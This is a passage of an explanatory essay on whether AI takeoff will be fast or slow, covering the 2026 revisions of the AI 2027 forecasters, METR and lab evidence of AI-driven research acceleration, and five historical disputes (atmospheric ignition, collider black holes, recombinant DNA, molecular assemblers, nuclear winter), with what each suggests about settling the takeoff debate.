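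The first change followed both events and improvements to their forecasting model. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) then scored the scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. For example, the scenario predicted that the best AI would score 85% on a test of fixing software bugs by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, however, slightly exceeded the forecast. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work, and the result depends on the averaging method. Weighting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75%, though they considered that a worse indicator. By July 2026, newer data had led them to raise their estimate from about 65% to about 75%.

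They also published forecasts of takeoff speed itself. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the time from full automation of coding to superintelligence was about one year, and Lifland's was about two.

By April their dates were moving earlier, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines were only slightly shorter but that they were more confident in their methods. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. They had come to distrust extrapolating the length of tasks AI can do, because people disagree about whether growth in task length will speed up and nobody knows what length would amount to full automation.

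On 5 November, METR published an investigation of Anthropic. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. METR estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had been gaining points on a combined index of tests 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It also guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the extra speed. AI's contribution alone would then make progress about 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7.

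Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) call this very unexpected in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. METR's figure is also five months ahead of the "AI 2027" scenario. All the forecasters who signed the update now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down substantially. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028, so they see a good chance that this will happen less than a year after the superhuman AI researcher arrives.

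Events have moved these authors, in both directions and by more than any argument moved the participants in the eight-week study. Whether they moved by the right amount depends on how reliable METR's estimate is. Under other assumptions about how hard the test questions were, METR's figure for the total speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times. If AI caused 80% of the extra speed in each case, AI alone added between 8% and 150%. METR called the 80% a guess, and it removed from the public version the evidence that growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration.

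Part of the new forecast also comes from keeping only the runs of the old model that match METR's estimate. At most 4% of the runs had reached a speed-up that large, so that part rests on a small and unusual sample. When an observation is that surprising, it is reasonable to suspect the measurement as well as the model. But Lifland and colleagues also used simpler methods, most of which pointed to late 2027 or 2028.

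### Common ground that lasted a year

Narayanan and Kapoor's revisions are harder to measure because the two rarely give dates. Their clearest statement is *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which they wrote with Kokotajlo, Lifland, Thomas Larsen and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini and published in Asterisk in late 2025. It grew out of a two-day workshop that July, where people from both camps looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

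The six authors listed 11 points of agreement. Several are about policy, such as independent audits, government expertise and the danger of a secret intelligence explosion, and others are forecasts. They agreed that until strong AGI exists, AI will behave like a normal technology, because whenever AI automates one part of research, something else becomes the bottleneck. They thought AI could well match human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 but still fail to book a flight reliably in 2029. They also thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029.

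The "AI 2027" team also conceded that AI is a normal technology for now, and Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that their own view will have failed if companies build and deploy strong AGI within a decade. These concessions mostly clarified what each side already thought. Narayanan and Kapoor write in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that a middle ground is hard to find partly because people committed to one worldview struggle to understand another.

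The agreement about dates no longer holds. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen agreed "only barely" that strong AGI would not come before 2029, and a year later two of them thought something very like it might well arrive before 2028. In this case, new evidence made the two sides' views diverge, as it should when they had agreed about the near future for different reasons.

Some of the forecasts both sides shared also look doubtful. Both expected research to speed up before AGI, but not dramatically, and METR's figure of 1.7 is at least close to a dramatic speedup. They also expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently.

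### How each side can read the autumn of 2026

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. *Understanding AI* reported the result, and a computer has checked every step. In 2025, the median expert on the forecasting panel had given a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, such as this one, by 2040. The most optimistic quarter gave at least 81% and the most pessimistic quarter 30% or less, so the proof is evidence for the first group's forecasts over the second's by a factor of at least 2.7.

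Someone who expects a fast takeoff can point out that AI took 16 months to go from failing the hardest Olympiad problem to proving the Riemann hypothesis, and that AI research needs the same kind of insight. Someone who expects a slow one can answer that the build-up was visible, since AI reached silver-medal standard in 2024 and gold in 2025, then solved open problems. Someone who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's position can argue that mathematics is the easiest field for AI to transform, because a computer can check a proof without any patients, customers or regulators. They can add that Alpöge has said he guided the approach until near the end.

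The second piece of evidence is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. OpenAI published its record for predicting its own code, and METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. Both sides of the 2021 debate had assumed that loss would fall smoothly, and Gwern worried that abilities might jump even while it did. The acceleration is awkward for anyone who expected progress to stay smooth, but we can't tell from the figures what caused it. Human researchers may have found one very good idea, in which case the fall will slow again once they have used it up.

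OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

To see why both sides can welcome these numbers, suppose AI did its share of all research instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed.

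| Share of research done by AI | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 23% | 1.3 times |
| 46% | 1.9 times |
| 92% | 12.5 times |

The first doubling of AI's share hardly matters and the second matters enormously. A person who expects slow takeoff will dwell on the tasks where AI succeeds only a quarter of the time, since these hold everything else back. A person who expects fast takeoff will notice that the share doubled in seven months. (OpenAI's figures cover only tasks that people chose to hand over, so AI's share of all research is probably lower.)

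Google DeepMind's report of October 2026 seems to favour the slow side. According to Decrypt, AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and an internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. The company credited its latest model's above-trend score to more compute and investment. The table above weakens this evidence too, since both sides should expect heavy use of AI to bring little overall speed-up while people do an essential part of the work. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, which is hard to reconcile with the October report.

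METR's finding at Anthropic and DeepMind's finding about itself conflict, but both could be true, because the companies may use AI differently and the findings are based on different indices. Someone who already expects an intelligence explosion can dismiss DeepMind's figures as self-reported, and someone who doesn't can dismiss METR's as partly guesswork. Both criticisms are fair, but a reader who makes only one is judging unwelcome evidence more harshly.

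### Observations that would tell the cases apart

High benchmark scores fit both cases, as the joint statement said in advance. Famous proofs, growing use of AI by programmers and a moderate speed-up in research also fit both. Christiano and Yudkowsky both expected AI to help with AI research at some point, and even Narayanan and Kapoor expected some acceleration.

A better test is whether the speed-up leads to further speed-ups. Suppose AI progress now runs at 1.9 times its old pace. The pace could stay there if the gain came from a single round of improvements, or it could double every year if better AI keeps improving the research.

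| Time from now | Progress if the pace holds | Progress if the pace doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.0 years' worth | 1.1 years' worth |
| 1 year | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| 2 years | 3.8 | 8.2 |

After six months, the two futures would differ by less than the uncertainty in METR's estimate. After two years they would be easy to tell apart, but by then the second would have fit eight years of progress into two. The evidence that distinguishes them may therefore come too late to be much use as a warning. Companies could provide it sooner by publishing how fast their models improve when compute is held fixed, because that would show how much of the improvement comes from research rather than spending.

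Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they are more likely to be wrong if anyone achieves recursive self-improvement, where AI builds better AI without people holding up the process. "AI 2027" gives a date for testing its latest forecast, which will have done badly if 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher and companies have not slowed down. If companies have slowed down substantially, the lack of such a researcher by then will not show whether the forecast was wrong.

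Even a correct forecast for 2027 might not settle the argument between fast and slow takeoff. World output could not complete a four-year doubling before then, so an explosion immediately afterwards would count as fast on Christiano's test. But people would have seen several years of growing effects, from programming to mathematics, which is the kind of warning that slow takeoff was supposed to provide.

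## Have experts ever agreed about an unprecedented technology before it was built?

The evidence that separates a fast takeoff from a slow one may arrive too late to serve as a warning, so it matters whether experts have ever settled a similar question in advance. Five past disputes offer some evidence. Experts settled two mostly by reasoning and one mostly through experience, and two are still open. The disputes differ in whether the experts shared a theory, whether they could put a bound on the quantity that mattered, whether something similar had already happened in nature, and whether anyone could safely test the technology on a small scale.

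### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller asked a small group planning the atomic bomb at Berkeley what the explosion would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei release a lot of energy when they fuse. If the bomb made some nuclei fuse, and the heat made others fuse, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to direct the Los Alamos laboratory, was worried enough to travel to Michigan to tell his superior, Arthur Compton.

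Hans Bethe, who led the project's theorists, described what happened next in a 1991 interview, published in full in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015). Bethe calculated how easily two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to fuse and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely". His argument soon convinced Teller, who had raised the alarm, and then Oppenheimer when he got back. This happened three years before anyone exploded a bomb, so it counts against the claim that reasoning alone cannot bring experts to agree.

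The record is imperfect, partly because Bethe was recalling his own success almost half a century later. According to Nautilus, he told another interviewer in 1982 that he hadn't believed in the danger "from the first minute", so he had not changed his own mind. Compton's memoir also differs from Bethe's account. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that Compton and Oppenheimer concluded they would need experiments to rule the danger out. Bethe said that Compton kept worrying because he never saw the calculations.

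Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the full argument in a secret report in 1946. A nuclear fire can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains energy faster than it loses it. Fusion produces fast particles, which heat the nuclei around them. The nuclei pass some of this heat to electrons, which radiate it as X-rays. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so they escape.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three men chose assumptions that overstated the danger wherever they were unsure. For example, they assumed that nuclei fused whenever they collided with enough energy. Even with these assumptions, they calculated that the air would lose energy faster than it gained it at every temperature. The margin was smallest at a little over 100 billion degrees, where losses were still about 1.6 times gains. Bombs heat the air to only a few million degrees.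 The men still ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable", because their argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

That support came in the early 1950s, when Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the reactions. As Wiescher and Langanke describe, nitrogen fused less readily than the report had assumed. The measurements confirmed what most of the theorists had already agreed on. But some concern lasted throughout the testing programme, because hydrogen bombs released up to a thousand times as much energy as the first bomb.

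Outsiders took longer to persuade. In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported that Compton had approved the test after calculating the odds of disaster. Horgan gives her figure as slightly less than one in three million, while Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* gives it as three in a million, about nine times higher. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. The story caused another public argument in 1975. In 1979, physicists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory calculated that igniting even the oceans would require a 20-million-megaton bomb and 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as the oceans contain.

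### Could a collider make a dangerous black hole?

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which began running near Geneva in 2008, smashes protons together at very high energies. Some theories with extra dimensions of space predicted that these collisions would produce microscopic black holes. Physicists expected any black hole to evaporate through Hawking radiation within about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. But nobody had ever seen a black hole evaporate, and critics asked what would happen if one survived and began to swallow the Earth.

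The obvious reply was that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, already hit the Earth with more energy than the LHC can produce and haven't destroyed it. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, found a gap in this reply. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would move so fast that it might pass straight through the Earth, whereas one made by two beams colliding head-on could be slow enough to stay inside.

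Giddings and Mangano closed the gap in stages. Even a black hole made by a cosmic ray would slow down and stop inside the Earth if it had an electric charge, so the Earth's survival does rule out dangerous charged ones. A neutral black hole would first have to lose its charge, through a process that relies on the same quantum principles as evaporation. It would be very odd for a black hole to lose its charge but not evaporate, but Giddings and Mangano then assumed that this happened anyway.

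White dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop even a fast neutral black hole. Giddings and Mangano assumed the fastest possible growth inside the Earth and the slowest possible growth inside a star. A black hole's growth rate depends on the distance below which the extra dimensions would strengthen gravity. If this distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole would need longer than the Sun's remaining life to harm the Earth. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes would have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers know to be at least a billion years old. Every possible distance falls into at least one of these ranges, so a reader can accept the conclusion without knowing which theory of gravity is right.

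Giddings and Mangano's astronomical evidence relied on only eight white dwarfs whose mass, age and magnetic field were suitable. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), neutron stars could not settle the matter because their magnetic fields can reduce the energy of incoming cosmic rays, and many white dwarfs have the same problem.

This case shows experts agreeing before a machine ran, but it doesn't show many of them changing their minds, because few physicists had thought the black holes dangerous to begin with. Mainly, they gained a much better reason for confidence in place of a weak one.

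### When the safety argument is wrong

A calculation may show that a disaster is extremely unlikely, but the calculation itself may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what follows from this. Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the claim that the safety argument is sound:

P(*X*) = P(*X* if *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* if not *A*) × P(not *A*)

The probability of disaster given in a safety report applies only if the report's argument is sound. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, but its argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument would leave a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster. The possibility of a flaw then adds a one-in-a-million risk, which makes the total about a thousand times the reported figure. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is not a pessimistic guess, since Ord and colleagues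 cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that leading journals do.

Experts have agreed and been wrong even when the stakes were high. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test agreed that it would yield between four and eight megatons, but it yielded 15. They understood the physics but had left out the contribution of lithium-7, which turned out to supply most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

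An earlier collider, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, is a closer example. A 1999 analysis put the chance that it would produce dangerous "strange matter" at less than two in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere. It did have a flaw, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. The analysis treated the survival of the Earth and stars as evidence of safety, but people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however rare such planets are. Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected limit was even lower, at one in a trillion per year.

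The physicist Adrian Kent criticised the collider assessments in 2000. In *Fundamental physics, existential risks and human futures* (2025), he recalls much resistance from colleagues even to the idea that a risk should be weighed by its consequences. One published upper limit on the risk was two in 100,000, which allows for more than 100,000 expected deaths when multiplied by the world's population.

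The best protection against a flawed argument is a second, independent one. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Ord and colleagues praised Giddings and Mangano for building their case this way but thought it should not be the last word. Mangano once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), but no human reasoning is reliable enough to justify a number that small.

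This correction matters much more for people who think an AI catastrophe very unlikely than for people who are already worried. Suppose two people each allow a 5% chance that their reasoning about AI is badly flawed, and would put the chance of catastrophe at 10% if it were. Someone who initially arrives at 0.1% should raise that to about 0.6%, while someone who arrives at 20% should lower it to 19.5%. The sceptics in the eight-week study might answer that their estimates already allowed for being wrong, and some may have. Those estimates would not need the correction, which is meant for the output of an argument before such doubts are taken into account.

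Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it, so people who dismiss the existential risk from AI need a far stronger case than people who ask others to take it seriously. This rule is about precautions, so two people can accept it and still disagree about how likely the disaster is.

### Recombinant DNA: agreement by trial

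In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. One planned experiment would have put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Some biologists feared that modified bacteria would escape and spread disease, a risk nobody could calculate. Others replied that the laboratory strain was too weak to survive in people and that bacteria swap genes in nature anyway.

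In 1974 Paul Berg and other leading researchers asked their colleagues to postpone the most worrying experiments. About 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California the following February. They agreed on how to proceed even though they disagreed about how dangerous the work was. Most experiments could resume, with stricter containment for those that seemed riskier, and a few would have to wait. The US National Institutes of Health turned this agreement into formal guidelines in 1976.

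Researchers then tested the danger directly. In one experiment, they put the DNA of a mouse virus into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. Argument still played a part, because specialists in gut bacteria shared what they already knew about the laboratory strain. The institutes began relaxing the rules in the late 1970s, as laboratories gained experience without any known outbreak. The original fear had largely faded within about five years of Asilomar.

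Biologists could risk learning this way because they could start with weakened bacteria in a sealed room and stop if something went wrong. Scientists still argue about how dangerous it is to deliberately modify a pathogen, and a clean record with those bacteria is little evidence either way.

### Drexler and Smalley on molecular assemblers

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler predicted machines that would build almost anything by moving reactive molecules into precise positions. He thought these "assemblers" could transform industry and medicine but might also threaten life on Earth. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, thought assemblers were physically impossible. Baum (2003) introduced an exchange of four letters between them in *Nanotechnology*.

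In 2001, Smalley argued that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction, and that these fingers would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go of the atoms. Drexler answered that he had never proposed fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes (the parts of a cell that build proteins) carry out precise chemistry without them.

Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but he argued that enzymes work in water and that nothing that works only in water can make steel or crystalline silicon. Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together, and holding them in place would prevent most unwanted reactions. In his last letter, Smalley wrote that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction, and that Drexler was living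 in "a pretend world where atoms go where you want".

The exchange removed one misunderstanding, because both men agreed that the fingers would not work. They then disagreed about how many useful reactions a machine could carry out by position alone. Smalley expected very few, while Drexler expected enough to build a factory. In their letters, neither man worked through a specific reaction that the other would have accepted as a test. Smalley took Drexler's failure to provide a working strategy as a sign that Drexler secretly agreed with him.

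According to The New Atlantis (2004), no one had sustained a scientific case against Drexler. But the absence of a disproof is not evidence that anyone can build a general-purpose assembler. Drexler had asked for an independent review, and in 2006, the year after Smalley died, the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what such systems would achieve. Nobody has built an assembler of this kind since, which suggests that it is hard but can't show that it is impossible.

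### Nuclear winter after forty years

Nuclear winter differs slightly because the weapons already existed and the dispute was about the effects of using thousands of them. Johns Hopkins APL's *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (2024) traces the idea to a 1983 paper in which Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues calculated that smoke from burning cities would rise into the stratosphere, block sunlight and sharply cool much of the planet.

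Sagan (1983) wrote that apocalyptic predictions have to meet higher standards before people take them seriously. This sounds like the opposite of Price's rule, which is about the standard for dismissing a disaster, but the two are compatible if Sagan meant the standard for asserting that a disaster will follow.

Teller, by then a strong supporter of American nuclear weapons, did not deny that the planet might cool, but argued that there were too many uncertainties to know. Later studies softened the most extreme predictions, and Browne (1990), in *Nuclear winter theorists pull back*, reported that the five scientists who proposed the theory had lowered their own estimates. So analysis changed the minds of the people who had most to lose by changing them, but it didn't end the dispute. Interest fell after the Cold War and revived in 2007, when researchers calculated that even a war between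 India and Pakistan could seriously cool the climate.

The two sides now agree on part of the answer. Ross (2025) reports in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that studies largely agree that a lot of smoke high in the atmosphere would cause substantial global cooling. They disagree about how much smoke would get there, which depends on what burns in a modern city, whether separate fires merge into a firestorm and how much soot the rain washes out. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) warns that past city fires may be a poor guide because building materials and fire protection have changed. It adds that uncertainty accumulates at every step from the first explosion to the effects on society.

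Ross also finds that a scientist's employer has tended to predict their position. Researchers at universities and civilian agencies mostly expect severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons mostly doubt it. He is more suspicious of the weapons laboratories, though he grants that neither side has been politically neutral. When the data allow a wide range of answers, interests and loyalties can more easily influence which one people choose. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027, 44 years after the original paper.

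### Why some disputes ended

| | Accepted theory | Limit on the deciding quantity | Natural analogue | Safe small trials | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igniting the air | Yes | Yes | Weak | Only later | Most theorists agreed in 1942 |
| Black holes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Most physicists satisfied before the LHC ran |
| Recombinant DNA | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Largely settled in about five years |
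| Assemblers | Basic physics only | No | Disputed | Only for single reactions | Still open |
| Nuclear winter | For climate, not city fires | Too loose | Imperfect | Only for parts | Still open |

Drexler and Smalley accepted the same laws of physics but disagreed about what those laws allow a complicated machine to do. A natural analogue didn't resolve the disagreement either, because both men discussed the ribosome and each thought it supported his own side. White dwarfs worked better as an analogue because Giddings and Mangano had identified exactly how cosmic rays differ from a collider and then found objects for which the difference didn't matter.

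In the two disputes that reasoning settled, someone found a limit that held even under the worst assumptions. Physicists in the 1940s could disagree about how easily nitrogen fuses and still agree that the air would not burn, because even the highest rate they considered was too low to ignite it. Nuclear winter has no such limit. Plausible amounts of soot lead to anything from modest cooling to global famine, so experts who disagree about the inputs also disagree about the outcome. The biologists had no limit at first and used trials instead.

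Five hand-picked cases can't prove any of this, and with four conditions, several other patterns would fit them just as well. Both successes of pure reasoning came from physics, and in both the experts concluded that a project they wanted to pursue was safe, which is easier to agree on than an unwelcome conclusion. The selection could also understate how often experts agree, because disputes they settle quickly leave little for historians to find.

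### Which of these conditions does takeoff meet?

There is no accepted theory of AI takeoff. Bethe could draw on established nuclear physics, but nobody has an equally well-tested account of how research effort turns into new abilities.

There is no useful limit yet on *r*, the returns to AI research, either, though it is the deciding quantity. Estimates fall on both sides of 1, the threshold for runaway progress. To copy the argument of 1946, someone who expects a slow takeoff would have to grant every assumption that favours a fast one and still show that *r* is below 1. At present, *r* comes out well above 1 under those assumptions and well below 1 under the opposite ones.

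A more modest limit may be possible. If every major improvement required a new three-month training run, ten improvements in a row would take two and a half years, which would rule out a takeoff within days. But this limit holds only if AI can't improve itself substantially between training runs, and people who expect a fast takeoff would dispute that.

The closest natural analogue to AI takeoff is the evolution of human intelligence. Christiano identified an important difference when he argued that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science. Giddings and Mangano found a similar difference in their own analogue, since black holes made by cosmic rays would move too fast for Earth to stop. But they also had the white dwarf, a second natural case in which the difference disappears, and Christiano and Yudkowsky have no equivalent.

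Small trials are the most promising of the four. Ho and Whitfill's proposed experiment on compute budgets would resemble the Oak Ridge measurements, which replaced an assumed number with a measured one. But a trial that still relies on people may not show what would happen without them. A trial without people would be more informative, but it could start the process it was meant to study. The biologists didn't have this problem because they could kill their bacteria after an experiment.

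Of the five disputes, the one over nuclear winter currently looks most like the debate over AI takeoff. Many experts on both sides of the takeoff debate could accept that progress would accelerate sharply if AI did all the research, returns to research stayed high and computing power were no obstacle. They disagree about whether those conditions will hold, just as climate scientists disagree about how much soot would reach the stratosphere. Scientists can't burn a modern city to measure the soot, but AI companies could now measure some of the unknown quantities in the takeoff debate.
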